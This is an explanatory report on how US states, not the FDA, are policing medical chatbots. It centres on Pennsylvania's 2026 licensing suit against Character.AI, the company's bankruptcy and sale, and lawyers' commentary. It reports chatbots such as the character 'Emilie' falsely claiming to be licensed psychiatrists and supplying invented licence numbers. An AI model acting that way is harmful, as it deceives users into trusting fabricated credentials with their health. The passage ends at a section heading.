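# Medical Chatbots after Pennsylvania's Lawsuit against Character.AI: State Enforcement and the FDA's Inaction

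## Who regulates a chatbot that gives medical advice

A medical chatbot, loosely defined, is any conversational program that people ask about their health. Most run on large language models, which engineers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. These models can produce fluent, personal replies to questions about a rash or a blood test. No single American authority regulates medical chatbots. State medical boards license doctors and pursue people who practise without a licence. State attorneys general enforce the laws against deceptive business practices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a federal agency, regulates medical devices, which include some software.

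Becker (2026) wrote *States Confront Oversight Of Medical Chatbots While FDA Stands Down* for the law firm Akin after Pennsylvania's medical board sued the maker of Character.AI over a character that claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. Becker saw the suit as part of a trend in which states lead on health AI while the FDA does not act. This raises the question of whether the states really are filling a gap left by the FDA and, if so, whether old laws written for human doctors and ordinary sellers are enough.

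### Who asks, and what they ask

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, conducted in June 2026. It found that 34% of adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter used them to work out what was causing their symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. These uses come closest to a doctor's own work. Almost all the users called the information at least somewhat helpful, but that is a measure of satisfaction and only weak evidence of accuracy.

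Other polls found similar rates. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), from the health-policy organisation KFF, found that 32% of adults had turned to chatbots for health information in the past year. KFF's June survey, *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026), put monthly use of AI for health at 29%, up from 17% two years earlier. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), a survey with Gallup, reported the lowest figure, one adult in four, or more than 66 million people. Wording probably explains part of the spread, because Pew asked about eight separate purposes, and a list reminds people of things they would otherwise forget.

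Younger and richer adults are more likely to use chatbots for health. Pew found that 44% of adults under 30 did so, against 17% of those 65 and over, and 48% of upper-income adults, against 28% of lower-income ones. Yet among people who use AI for health, KFF found that the young and the poor were more likely to name the cost of care, or trouble getting it, as a major reason. The people with the worst access to a doctor are therefore not the heaviest users, but they may be less able to check a chatbot's answer with one.

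### Three kinds of chatbot

Character.AI is a role-play platform where users create characters, each with a name and a personality, for other users to talk to. The Pennsylvania Department of State, in its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), says the platform has over twenty million monthly users and over eighteen million characters. Some of these characters are doctors, and the company's position is that all of the characters are fiction. Because users write the characters, such a platform may also invoke Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. It is less clear how far that protection extends to sentences that the company's own model generates.

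General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built to handle nearly any subject, including medicine. Dedicated health products are narrower. Doctronic's chatbot assesses patients and renews certain prescriptions in a trial in Utah. Limbic offers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent, MedTech Dive reported in September 2026.

For dedicated products, it is often useful to distinguish the company that builds an AI system (the developer) from the company that offers it to users or patients (the deployer). A clinic may deploy a chatbot that a start-up built on a third company's language model. The company behind Character.AI is both developer and deployer, and users create the characters.

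### One conversation, several laws

In a hypothetical case, a woman in Baltimore finds a chatbot app through an advertisement promising "a doctor's answer without the wait". She tells the chatbot that she has felt low for two months, sleeps badly and has stopped seeing her friends. It answers that this looks like depression, suggests the antidepressant sertraline and names a starting dose. When she asks whether it is qualified to give this advice, it replies that it is a psychiatrist with a Maryland licence.

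The claim to a licence is the easiest part of this for a medical board to act on. Lawyers call it *holding out*, which means presenting oneself as licensed or qualified. Licensing laws forbid anyone without a licence to do this, even if no treatment follows. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Unauthorized practice of medicine and surgery*, uses the older phrase "hold forth". It bans holding forth through a title such as "physician", or in any other way, and lists it separately from practising. Delaware's statute, in the copy on the legal database Counsel Stack, instead treats holding out as a form of practising medicine. So does the model text in *Guidelines for the Structure and Function*, which the Federation of State Medical Boards, the boards' national association, wrote for legislatures to borrow from.

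The reason for the ban goes back at least a century. The Superior Court of Pennsylvania (1921) approved an earlier ruling that the licensing statute existed to reserve "the right to invite public confidence" in a doctor's skill for people whom a state board had examined and licensed. On that view, the wrong lies in the misplaced trust, whether or not anyone follows the advice, so the woman in Baltimore has been wronged even if the advice about sertraline is sound.

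The diagnosis and the drug raise a different issue, the *practice of medicine*, which includes diagnosing, treating or prescribing for people. Every state reserves this to licence holders and defines it in its own statute. MedChi, Maryland's state medical society, sets out that state's broad definition in *Practice Medicine, Definition under Maryland Law*. It covers emotional as well as physical ailments, includes people who only profess or attempt to diagnose, and applies "with or without compensation", so a free app would not be exempt on that ground. An encyclopaedia article on depression may name the same illness and drug, but unlike the chatbot, it does not match them to a particular reader's sleep and two months of low mood. If a human stranger had typed the chatbot's answer, a medical board would have a good case for calling it practice. It is much less certain whether a program, or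 the company behind it, can practise medicine at all.

If a chatbot gives medical advice to a patient in Maryland, Maryland's board would handle the case, wherever the company has its offices, if the state follows the FSMB's rule that practice happens where the patient is. According to the FSMB's *Guide to Medical Regulation in the United States*, every state has a medical practice act and a board to enforce it, typically made up of volunteer doctors and members of the public. Most of a board's everyday power is over its own licensees, whom it can investigate, suspend or strike off. These powers don't deter a company that has no licence, but a board can also ask a court for an injunction ordering an unlicensed person or company to stop. Pennsylvania's act makes this fairly easy, since the board does not have to show that anybody was hurt.

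The Baltimore app's advertisement could also fall under a *consumer-protection law*, a state statute against unfair or deceptive business practices. Every state has one, as NCLC's *Unfair, Deceptive and Abusive Practices (UDAP)* notes, and NAAG's *Consumer Protection 101* explains that most of these statutes make the attorney general the main enforcer. An attorney general can also investigate before suing by issuing a civil investigative demand, a power that most private litigants lack, according to Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General*. Such a demand could require the company behind the app to hand over test results and internal messages about whether "a doctor's answer" was ever true.

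The false licence is also a deceptive statement, so it can concern both offices. Character.AI has already faced claims under both kinds of law. Kentucky's attorney general sued the company in January 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) describes that case as a consumer-law action over harm to minors. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* reports that the allegations included chatbots calling themselves licensed mental-health professionals. Some legislatures have gone further and passed AI-specific statutes. Becker mentions bans on AI systems using health professionals' titles, limits on mental-health chatbots and duties to disclose.

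The FDA would first consider what the app is for. Federal law defines a *medical device* as a product, including software, intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* gives the full statutory definition, which covers products from tongue depressors to pacemakers. Whether an app qualifies depends almost entirely on its *intended use*, the purpose its maker gives it. The FDA need not rely on the maker's word to establish that purpose. Under the test in *Step 1*, part of the agency's online guide for software makers, it can also consider the product's design and the circumstances in which it reaches the public.

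The advertisement is therefore also evidence of the app's purpose. A depression questionnaire built into the app or a deal to offer the app through clinics would be evidence too. A small-print disclaimer that the app does not give medical advice would be some evidence to the contrary, but would not obviously outweigh the rest.

If the app is a device, its maker may need the FDA's permission before selling it. Most moderate-risk devices need clearance, and most high-risk devices need approval, which is more demanding. Some clinical decision support software is exempt, but this exemption covers only tools for health professionals, not those for patients. General wellness products are also exempt. The FDA can also use enforcement discretion, which means choosing not to enforce a rule against products it covers.

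Who regulates a chatbot that gives medical advice depends on the kind of chatbot, even if the conversation is identical. On a role-play platform, a chatbot's claim to hold a medical licence is just as false, but the company can argue that it sells entertainment, which makes the FDA's case harder. A dedicated mental-health app that always describes itself as software and never claims a licence does not present itself as a licensed professional, but its medical purpose is plain, starting with its name. General assistants are difficult for everyone because their makers may promise nothing medical, yet a quarter of adults ask a chatbot about their symptoms.

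### People and products

Under a long-standing division of authority, states regulate the people who practise medicine and the federal government regulates the products they use. For example, state boards oversee surgeons, and the FDA oversees pacemaker manufacturers.

*The history of state preemption and medical device regulation* (Thomason, Bucshon et al., 2026) traces the arrangement to 1976. Before then, the FDA could act against a bad device only after it was on the market, and it had trouble winning in court. States stepped in unevenly. California required its own approval of new devices, while other states required little or nothing. A federal committee attributed 751 deaths and more than 10,000 injuries to devices over ten years, and the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive that caused infections, sterility and deaths, drew more than 200,000 claims.

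Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which gave the FDA power to review risky devices before sale. The same law barred states from imposing safety requirements on devices "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. This displacement of state law by federal law is called *pre-emption*. It ended California's approval scheme but left the states in charge of medical practice. Thomason and colleagues want a similar clause for health AI, along with a modernised federal framework, because they think today's state AI laws are recreating the confusion that existed before 1976. The history supports their concern about the burden of fifty different sets of rules. But states acted first then because the federal government had not, which is roughly Becker's account of 2026.

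A chatbot fits the bargain badly because it looks like both the instrument and the practitioner. In *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight* (Payne, 2026), Christopher Robertson, a law professor at Boston University, says that software that tries to practise medicine can still be a device. He calls it "fallacious" to pick one category and send the chatbot to the matching regulator. Becker similarly says that a chatbot practising medicine under state law may well need FDA clearance. They seem to be right about the definitions, because the federal definition of a device doesn't depend on whether a state would also call the activity medical practice.

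In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the agency is considering a competency-based review, partly inspired by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed. This would move the FDA, a product regulator, somewhat closer to examining software the way a medical board examines doctors. But the paper is only a request for ideas, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that it leaves open which generative AI functions count as devices. When Payne asked in May whether doctor chatbots fall under federal regulation, the FDA declined to comment.

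That silence makes it harder for companies to use the 1976 clause against states. The clause protects device makers from state requirements that differ from federal ones, and the FDA has not yet written the federal requirements. A company that invoked the clause would also have to argue that its chatbot is a medical device, which the owner of a role-play platform probably wants to avoid.

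## Pennsylvania's lawsuit against Character.AI

On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine, a licensing board, sued Character Technologies, Inc., the owner of Character.AI, over a chatbot doctor. The case, No. 220 MD 2026, is in the Commonwealth Court, a statewide court. The board's nine-page petition relies on one conversation between a state investigator and a chatbot called "Emilie".

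### The task force

Governor Josh Shapiro announced an AI Enforcement Task Force on 27 February 2026, as Werner reported in *Pennsylvania Launches AI Literacy Toolkit and Enforcement Task Force* (2026). It is part of the Department of State, which oversees the state's licensing boards. According to the Shapiro Administration, the task force assesses whether companion chatbots, which are designed for conversation and companionship, are engaging in unlicensed practice and whether licensed professionals are misusing them. It also decides what enforcement should follow.

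*A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots*, White's article for the news outlet Spotlight PA, reports that the task force consists of 12 department employees. The department did not answer when White asked who they were or how it had chosen them. It also set up a form, a hotline and an email address for complaints. Its page on how to complain, *Report Unlicensed Practice by a Chatbot*, states that no AI chatbot holds a licence for any health profession in Pennsylvania.

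By early May the department had received 18 complaints, in a state of about 13 million people. It is unclear whether any concerned Character.AI. A spokesperson told White that the source of the complaint behind the lawsuit was "confidential". Shapiro told CNN that the administration had challenged the department to try the technology and see what risks it posed. Both accounts could be true, but neither shows that a member of the public mistook a character for a real doctor.

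Shapiro's budget proposal also called for new laws on companion chatbots. They would require age verification with parental consent, detection of threats of violence or self-harm, and regular reminders that the user is not talking to a human, and they would ban sexual or violent content featuring children. None of these measures would directly forbid a chatbot to claim a medical licence, although the reminders might make such a claim less convincing. The administration relied on the existing Medical Practice Act to deal with chatbots that claimed to be doctors.

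### The conversation with "Emilie"

The investigator, William C. King, looks into professional misconduct for the Pennsylvania Department of State. According to the department, King opened a free Character.AI account while in Harrisburg, using a state government email address. Shapiro later emphasized this on CNN, saying that the investigators "were not masking who they were". His administration reproduced the interview in *Governor Shapiro Sues Character.AI in First-of-Its-Kind Crackdown on AI Chatbots*. Shapiro's statement was true of the sign-up, but King posed as a patient in the chat.

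King typed "psychiatry" into the platform's search box and found many characters. He picked Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told the chatbot that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. It mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment.

King then asked whether Emilie could carry out the assessment to see if medication might help. "Well technically, I could," the chatbot replied. "It's within my remit as a Doctor." It said it had attended medical school at Imperial College London, had practised for seven years, and had a specialty in psychiatry and full registration with the General Medical Council, which licenses doctors in the United Kingdom.

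King then asked whether Emilie was licensed in Pennsylvania, and the chatbot answered, "I actually am licensed in PA." It added that it had done "a stint in Philadelphia for a while" and gave a licence number, PS306189. The department says this is not a valid Pennsylvania medical licence number.

The chatbot claimed a Pennsylvania licence only after King asked whether it had one, and the company could argue that the question invited a role-play character to stay in role. But a cautious patient would ask the same question, since it is the most obvious check available within the chat. That check fails if the character says yes and supplies a licence number. King's department could find out that the number was false by consulting its own records, but an ordinary user would have to know that those records exist and leave the chat to search them.

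The exchange in the petition is strong evidence that Emilie falsely claimed to be licensed, but weaker evidence that it practised medicine. The department does not allege that Emilie completed an assessment, made a firm diagnosis or recommended a drug. Shapiro went further on CNN, saying the chatbot was "dispensing medical advice" within minutes and giving out "really dangerous" information, but the exchange only weakly supports the claim of dangerous advice. Still, offering to assess someone for medication goes beyond claiming a false licence, because it invites the user to treat the conversation as a consultation.

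The department also counted about 45,500 user interactions with Emilie by 17 April 2026. It did not define an interaction, so the figure could be for conversations or single messages, and it covers users everywhere. The figure shows that other people used the character King found, but not how many people in Pennsylvania talked to Emilie or how many of them believed what it said.

The administration's round-up of press coverage includes a headline from the television station WNEP, whose journalists said the bot had given them a real doctor's licence number. If the report is right, this is worse than misleading patients with a number that matches nobody, because a real number could also pass a quick check and attach the doctor's name to a chatbot's advice. The board did not make this allegation in its petition.

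### One count and no claim for money

The petition contains one count, alleging a violation of the Medical Practice Act. The state makes no consumer-protection claim and does not seek damages or a fine.

The board's argument combines two sections of the act. Section 422.10 forbids anyone but a medical doctor to practise medicine, to "purport to practice" it, or to hold forth as a doctor. Section 422.38 makes it unlawful to practise, or to "attempt to offer to practice", without a licence.

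The board argues that Emilie was holding out when it used the title of psychiatrist and when it gave a false licence number. It reads section 422.10 as defining unauthorised practice to include holding out. Because Character Technologies did this through its AI system and has no licence, the board argues that the court should order it to stop.

The act does not name psychiatrist among its titles, but this is unlikely to hurt the board's case, because the list is expressly incomplete and the act also bans holding oneself out as a doctor in any other way, which would cover the licence number. Attributing the character's conduct to the company is harder. The board says at one point that Character Technologies practises medicine "by allowing" a character that holds itself out as a doctor to talk to the public, and at another that the company itself engaged in unauthorised practice "through the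 use of" its AI system. On the first version, the company is at fault for failing to stop someone or something else, while on the second, the chatbot is the company's tool, like a sign on a door. The petition cites no earlier case for either version, and a court could accept one and reject the other.

If the board wins that point, the rest of the act helps it a great deal. The board need not prove an injury, so it does not matter that King was never really a patient. Under section 422.38, a court that finds unlawful practice "shall enjoin" the offender until the offender obtains a licence. Unlike a person, a chatbot company could not qualify for one, so an injunction against it would in effect be permanent.

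The petition does not specify what the company would have to do to comply. The board asks only that it "cease and desist from engaging in the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery". Deleting Emilie would be easy, but it would be much harder to prevent all of the platform's characters from ever claiming a licence, or to remove every character that users have written as a doctor. The judge or a settlement would have to determine which of these measures is required.

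The plaintiff is the State Board of Medicine, acting for the Commonwealth through the Department of State, whose lawyers signed the petition. Pennsylvania's attorney general, whom voters elect separately from the governor, is not a party. Some accounts of the case get these facts wrong. The attorney general's absence probably explains why there is no consumer-protection claim, since attorneys general usually enforce those laws.

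Pennsylvania filed the suit on Friday, 1 May, at 3:16 pm, according to the court's stamp. Levy (2026), writing for the Associated Press, correctly gave the day as Friday, but some summaries give 9 May. *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026), an NPR story carried by Michigan Public, gives Tuesday, which was 5 May. NPR probably mistook the day of the governor's announcement for the filing date.

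The governor's office announced that the state was seeking a *preliminary injunction*, a temporary order that would bind the company during the case, but the petition contains no such request. The state's lawyers could have asked for the injunction in a separate application, though the announcement alone does not establish that they did. Without a preliminary injunction, the company could leave its characters unchanged until the court reached a final decision.

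### The company's reply

Character.AI would not discuss the lawsuit, but a spokesperson told NPR that users create the platform's characters, which are "fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying". Every chat carries a notice that the character is not a real person and that users should treat everything it says as fiction. The company also warns users against relying on characters for professional advice. According to White, the company said the fiction notices were in place before the board sued.

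The petition never mentions these notices, though they bear on whether Emilie misled users. The board may think them irrelevant because the act forbids holding out, and the sections the board quotes contain no exception for people who also post a disclaimer. A licensing board would probably be skeptical of a person who displayed a false medical diploma beside a small sign reading "for entertainment."

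Still, the context is different on a site where people go to talk to invented characters. An actor who plays a surgeon isn't practising medicine, and the audience knows it. Character.AI's problem is that users could question Emilie, and when King did, the character told him that it really did have a licence, contradicting the banner that said everything was fiction. Neither the board nor the company has published evidence on which message users tend to believe. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told White that she doubted such disclaimers get through to users, though this is an informed opinion and not a measurement. *Multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (2026), the article for which White interviewed her, also found bots on five other sites giving out false Pennsylvania licence numbers.

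Whether a user created Emilie is also relevant to whether Section 230 protects the company. The law firm Dechert describes the character as user-created too, though the board does not say who made it. A user may well have written "Doctor of psychiatry", but the company's language model generated the claim to be licensed in Pennsylvania, in reply to a question the character's creator could not have seen.

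### No reported ruling

Character Technologies originally had thirty days from service to respond to the petition. In July the law firm Troutman (2026) reported that the court had granted a continuance (a postponement) and that the company's answer was due by 1 September.

By early December, seven months after the board sued, no ruling had been reported. There is also no public account of whether Character.AI filed an answer or what it said. The case seems to have remained open into the autumn, because state attorneys general were still describing it in terms of the board's allegations in mid-October. Lawyers treat the lawsuit as the leading example of a medical board acting against a chatbot, but as far as is publicly known, it has not settled any legal question.

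On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It said it would look for a buyer to keep the platform running and would wind the platform down if it didn't find one.

Character.AI spent more on computing alone than it earned, so its bankruptcy should not be attributed to Pennsylvania's board. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration. The company spent $56.1 million on computing between January and August 2026, or about $7 million a month, while its revenue from all sources had never exceeded $5.3 million in a month. By August it was losing $8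 million to $9 million a month.

The company itself said that legal costs contributed. Families had sued over suicides and mental-health crises among young users, and the company settled several of those cases in January on undisclosed terms. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry in 2025 into Character.AI and six other chatbot providers. Pennsylvania's petition was a minor expense by comparison because it sought no money, though an order to police millions of characters would have been expensive to obey.

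### Why the suit could continue in bankruptcy

A bankruptcy filing triggers an *automatic stay*, which pauses most lawsuits against the company. The stay keeps creditors from racing each other to collect the company's remaining money, and it gives the company time to organise a sale or a plan for paying its debts. A private plaintiff seeking damages from Character Technologies would normally have to stop the lawsuit and file a claim in the bankruptcy case.

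Under the Bankruptcy Code (11 U.S.C. 362(b)(4)), the automatic stay does not block a government's action to enforce its "police and regulatory power". Police power here means a state's general authority to protect public health, safety and welfare. The government may also enforce a judgment it wins, unless the judgment is for money. The exception exists because bankruptcy should protect a company from its creditors without letting it break the law while it reorganises.

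The board's suit appears to fit the police-power exception to bankruptcy's automatic stay. Licensing doctors is one of the most familiar uses of the police power, and the board wants an order about future conduct, with no payment to the state. Courts are more sceptical when a government is in effect a creditor trying to collect a debt. In *Penn Terra* (1984), the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania and Delaware allowed Pennsylvania's environmental agency to keep enforcing clean-up obligations against a bankrupt coal company, even though the work would cost the company money. An order to remove false doctors from a website looks easier to defend than the clean-up order.

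However, the exception only allows the suit to continue. It does not strengthen the board's reading of the Medical Practice Act, and a bankruptcy judge has other powers to restrain a lawsuit that threatens the bankruptcy proceedings. Reportedly, no court has ruled on whether the exception covers this case. The board must also decide whether an order against Character Technologies is still worth having if the company is about to transfer its platform to someone else.

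### The sale, and the states' conditions

On 14 October, two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, a coalition of attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, filed a notice in the bankruptcy court to protect their states' position. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that they cited the medical board's lawsuit and said their own investigations had found possible violations involving chatbots that posed as licensed professionals. They had tried to negotiate terms with the company before the bankruptcy but "could not reach agreement". Kentucky's attorney general was still the only one to have sued.

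The attorneys general's notice set out conditions for any buyer, including the removal of characters that hold themselves out as therapists, doctors or attorneys. This condition is much more specific than what the medical board had asked for in May. It would remove all such characters, in every state, without anyone having to prove that a chatbot can practise medicine. But it was a request, and the attorneys general reserved the right to object to a sale or bring enforcement actions later.

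The states' first formal objection was to the bidding rules. Disney had offered $20 million for a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of Character.AI's technology and other intellectual property. Character.AI wanted Disney as its *stalking horse*, an opening bidder whose offer sets a minimum for others. According to Rijo's *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (2026), 40 states and the District of Columbia joined objections to the rules. On 30 October Judge Brendan Shannon indicated that he would overrule the objections, and the court approved the rules on 4 November. Disney would still receive a $700,000 fee if it lost, and a rival for the same assets had to offer at least $21.7 million.

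In November the states challenged a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*, reported more than 21 million American accounts, with more than 2.1 million registered to minors. Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, counted 41 states in the challenge, including Pennsylvania, and the District of Columbia. The dispute is mostly about privacy, but it also concerns health because the chats include users' disclosures about their mental health, as the October notice pointed out. Anyone who confided in Emilie, believing it was a psychiatrist, would have left those disclosures in the records the company was now selling.

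Two bidders won the auction. The company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC would buy the platform, including the brand, apps and AI models, for more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney would get its licence for $20 million. *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), from The News International, reports that the cash part of the platform bid is $24.7 million and that an investment fund called Octave Fund I backs the buyer. Judge Shannon still has to approve both deals at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around 31 December.

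If the sale goes through, Character.AI will avoid the threatened closure and keep running under a new owner. User accounts and chat histories will move with the platform, except those of users under 18. The attorneys general warned in October that weak age checks had probably led the company to record many minors as adults, so this exception may miss many of those it is meant to protect.

The sale complicates matters for the medical board. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company told bidders that it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, to the fullest extent the law allows. Such an order generally shields a buyer from claims over what the seller did, but the buyer would still have to follow Pennsylvania's licensing law after the sale. If a character tells a user in Pittsburgh next year that it has a state medical licence, the board could sue the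 new owner over that conversation.

The existing petition, though, names only Character Technologies, which would no longer operate the platform after the sale. The board could try to bring the buyer into the case, or it could start again with a new investigator and a new conversation. Either would take time, and a new suit would not settle whether the 2026 petition was right. The buyer could also reduce the problem by removing the characters that claim to be doctors, as the attorneys general asked. When Character.AI announced the sale, it said the buyer was committed to its existing safety and privacy standards but did not mention these characters.

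## How lawyers and scholars read the lawsuit

No court has yet ruled on the board's petition, so what it means for other chatbots is still a matter of opinion. Law firms gave their opinions quickly, and at least four other firms had written to clients about the case before Akin published Becker's article on 20 May. Such articles are partly advertising. Alston & Bird (2026), for example, advised businesses with chatbots to adopt "robust governance", which is the kind of work law firms charge for. They therefore have a reason to play up the danger of a lawsuit, but they may still be right, and anyone can check their account of the statutes against the text.

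### Whether old laws are enough

Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem* (2026) makes the boldest case for relying on existing law. Because state licensing rules usually don't mention any technology, the firm concludes that they probably apply to AI tools as they do to people, and that the lack of an AI statute "does not leave a regulatory gap".

Other firms largely agree. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026) points out that Pennsylvania sued even though it had no law on AI in health care. Any state with a broadly worded ban on unlicensed practice could make the same argument, and according to McDermott's *Character flaw*, nearly every state has a similar ban.

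The statutes are broad, as the firms say, but Duane Morris goes too far in saying that the unresolved case "already shows" there is no gap. So far the case shows only that one board is willing to sue. Randi Seigel, a partner at the law firm Manatt, told Payne that the case is novel because a user created the character, which raises the question of how closely a developer must police what its users do. Her comment is about as close as the published commentary comes to calling the suit misdirected.

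Dechert sets out the company's main defence, that users who have been told a conversation is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. The argument would work better against a user seeking damages than against the board, which does not have to show that anybody was hurt.

Athni (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Duane Morris, writing in *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals* that licensing, malpractice and consumer-protection laws had failed to keep pace. Athni is also concerned about products that imply a doctor's authority without claiming a licence, such as those marketed as an "AI doctor" or a "virtual physician" whose small print denies that they give medical advice. The two readings are closer than they look, because a licensing board can act much more easily against Emilie's false licence number than against a product like that.

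Pennsylvania's legislators have not treated the Medical Practice Act as sufficient. In March the state Senate voted 49–1 for a bill on companion chatbots (Smith, 2026, *Lehigh professor calls Pennsylvania's Character.AI lawsuit a 'practical' first step*). The bill would make operators disclose that the chatbot is a machine and direct users in crisis to real help, neither of which the Act was written to do.

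The claim that existing law is enough can also support an argument against new rules for AI companies. Sam Raus of Young Voices argues in *New Tools Don't Always Need New Rules* that the law already forbids deception and unlicensed practice. He argues that a New York proposal to limit what chatbots may tell people would mostly hurt patients who cannot afford a specialist. Duane Morris uses the same premise to warn companies that they could already be sued.

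### An easy case

The Petrie-Flom Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI*, by Roee Amir, Vardit Ravitsky and I. Glenn Cohen, is the most developed scholarly critique. They support the aim of stopping chatbots from posing as doctors but think the suit will have limited use as a precedent. They argue that if a licensing law can reach any chatbot, it should reach one that calls itself a psychiatrist and invents a licence number. Companies already have strong reasons to prevent such claims, and even stronger ones now that a board has sued.

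If companies do prevent their chatbots from claiming credentials, boards will be left with chatbots that still ask about symptoms and offer something like therapy. A court could rule for Pennsylvania without addressing those. Amir and colleagues accept that deterring the worst conduct would be a kind of success, but they think the harder cases may need rules written for conversational AI.

They expect cases like Emilie's to become rare, but this had not happened by early June. On 5 May, the day the governor announced the suit, Smith tried Character.AI, and a character called "Medical professional" said it was a "trained, licensed mental health professional". A month later, White found bots giving out false licence numbers on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI, five of ten popular companion and role-play platforms.

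White sometimes had to write a description to produce a doctor character, so the result does not show how often ordinary users encounter one. Characters on all of these platforms are also supposed to stay in role. Amir and colleagues could still be right about dedicated health apps, whose makers have less reason to let a chatbot pretend to be human.

### How much of a trend there was

A week after the board sued, MG+M's *Curb Your AI* (2026) described the suit as part of a "growing trend" of legislative and regulatory intervention. Becker described a more specific developing trend, of states leading "enforcement efforts" on health AI, but the only enforcement action in Becker's article is Pennsylvania's. The other evidence is legislation and Utah's trial of automated prescription renewals, and Becker presents the trial as an exception to the strict approach.

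There was somewhat more enforcement in May 2026 than Becker mentioned, but not much:

- Kentucky had sued Character.AI in January. Pennsylvania was only the second state to do so, MedCity News (2026) noted.
- Texas had been investigating Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio since August 2025 over chatbots presented as mental-health tools. It had not sued over this when McDermott wrote.
- In December 2025, 42 attorneys general sent a letter to Character.AI and 12 other companies, warning them that giving mental-health advice without a licence is illegal, according to Tech Brew's *The chatbot who cried doctor*.

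The December letter is the best evidence for Becker's reading, because so many states signed it and it relied on the idea of unlicensed practice. But a warning letter takes a state very little effort, and most signatories had not sued anyone over unlicensed practice by May. McDermott could also cite Florida's consumer-protection suit against OpenAI, but Florida filed that on 1 June, after Becker's article appeared.

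The trend in legislation was much stronger. Dechert read the suit alongside laws in Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee that restrict AI in mental-health care. The law firm Cooley linked it to a new Delaware law that bars any "nonhuman entity" from practising medicine or using titles such as "doctor", and suggests that legislatures may increasingly want to address the issue expressly. The Delaware law slightly weakens Duane Morris's reading, because the state already had a licensing statute. But legislatures often spell out what they believe the law already requires, so the new law does not prove that there was a gap.

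Becker sees the result as a changing patchwork of state rules that leaves developers, providers and users uncertain. Becker also raises the possibility of applying state restrictions on the *corporate practice of medicine*, which the board did not use. These generally limit ordinary companies' power to practise medicine or to employ doctors to do it for them.

### What the firms predicted

None of the firms said outright that other boards would sue. Becker wrote that the suit "may not be the last", and McDermott wrote that it could serve as a model. Cooley thought the conditions were right for the case to "open the floodgates" but that it was too early to say whether it would. Troutman Pepper Locke expected other states to watch whether Pennsylvania won. In TechTarget's *Pennsylvania vs. Character.AI*, Jordan Cohen of the law firm Akerman said that if the state succeeded, he saw no reason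 why other regulators and attorneys general wouldn't bring similar claims.

Troutman Pepper Locke was less careful in describing what states were already doing. It wrote that "some state medical boards" were starting to investigate AI platforms, but its only example was Pennsylvania.

### Why the FDA is missing

Becker's third claim is that the FDA has left regulating medical chatbots to the states. By May, Becker had seen no enforcement or specific guidance on them from the agency. Some legal scholars have criticised the agency's inaction more sharply.

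Cooley agrees that the states have done most of the enforcement but attributes the FDA's absence to timing and limited resources. It warns companies not to treat the agency's silence as a settled position, because the agency's existing powers are more than sufficient. Jordan Cohen instead blames policy, telling TechTarget that the federal government was taking a "hands-off, AI maximalist approach" that left states to fill the gap. Neither cites an FDA statement, so both explanations are informed guesses.

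How long the states keep leading depends partly on why the FDA hasn't acted. If the agency is merely slow, federal rules could eventually displace some of what the states are doing. If federal policy is to keep regulation light, the federal government may try to stop the states without putting much in their place. Cooley cites a December 2025 presidential order that calls for challenges to state AI laws and for a federal framework that would override conflicting ones. Tech Brew notes that such a framework might have more trouble displacing ordinary licensing rules than AI-specific statutes. That would be an advantage of Pennsylvania's choice to sue under an old law, though Duane Morris doesn't mention it.

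In *Primary Care Shortages Are Driving Patients to AI*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, before Pennsylvania sued, Gardner and Singer (2026) argue that the FDA already influences chatbots considerably, with rules limiting what they do. They say that a tool risks becoming a medical device when it moves from general information to individual guidance, so developers keep their products vague to avoid a costly review. This is a plausible account of a cautious company's incentives, though Gardner and Singer name no product that a developer weakened for this reason. It doesn't fit Character.AI very well, because its chatbot Emilie was not vague.

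### Doctors, consumer groups and critics of licensing

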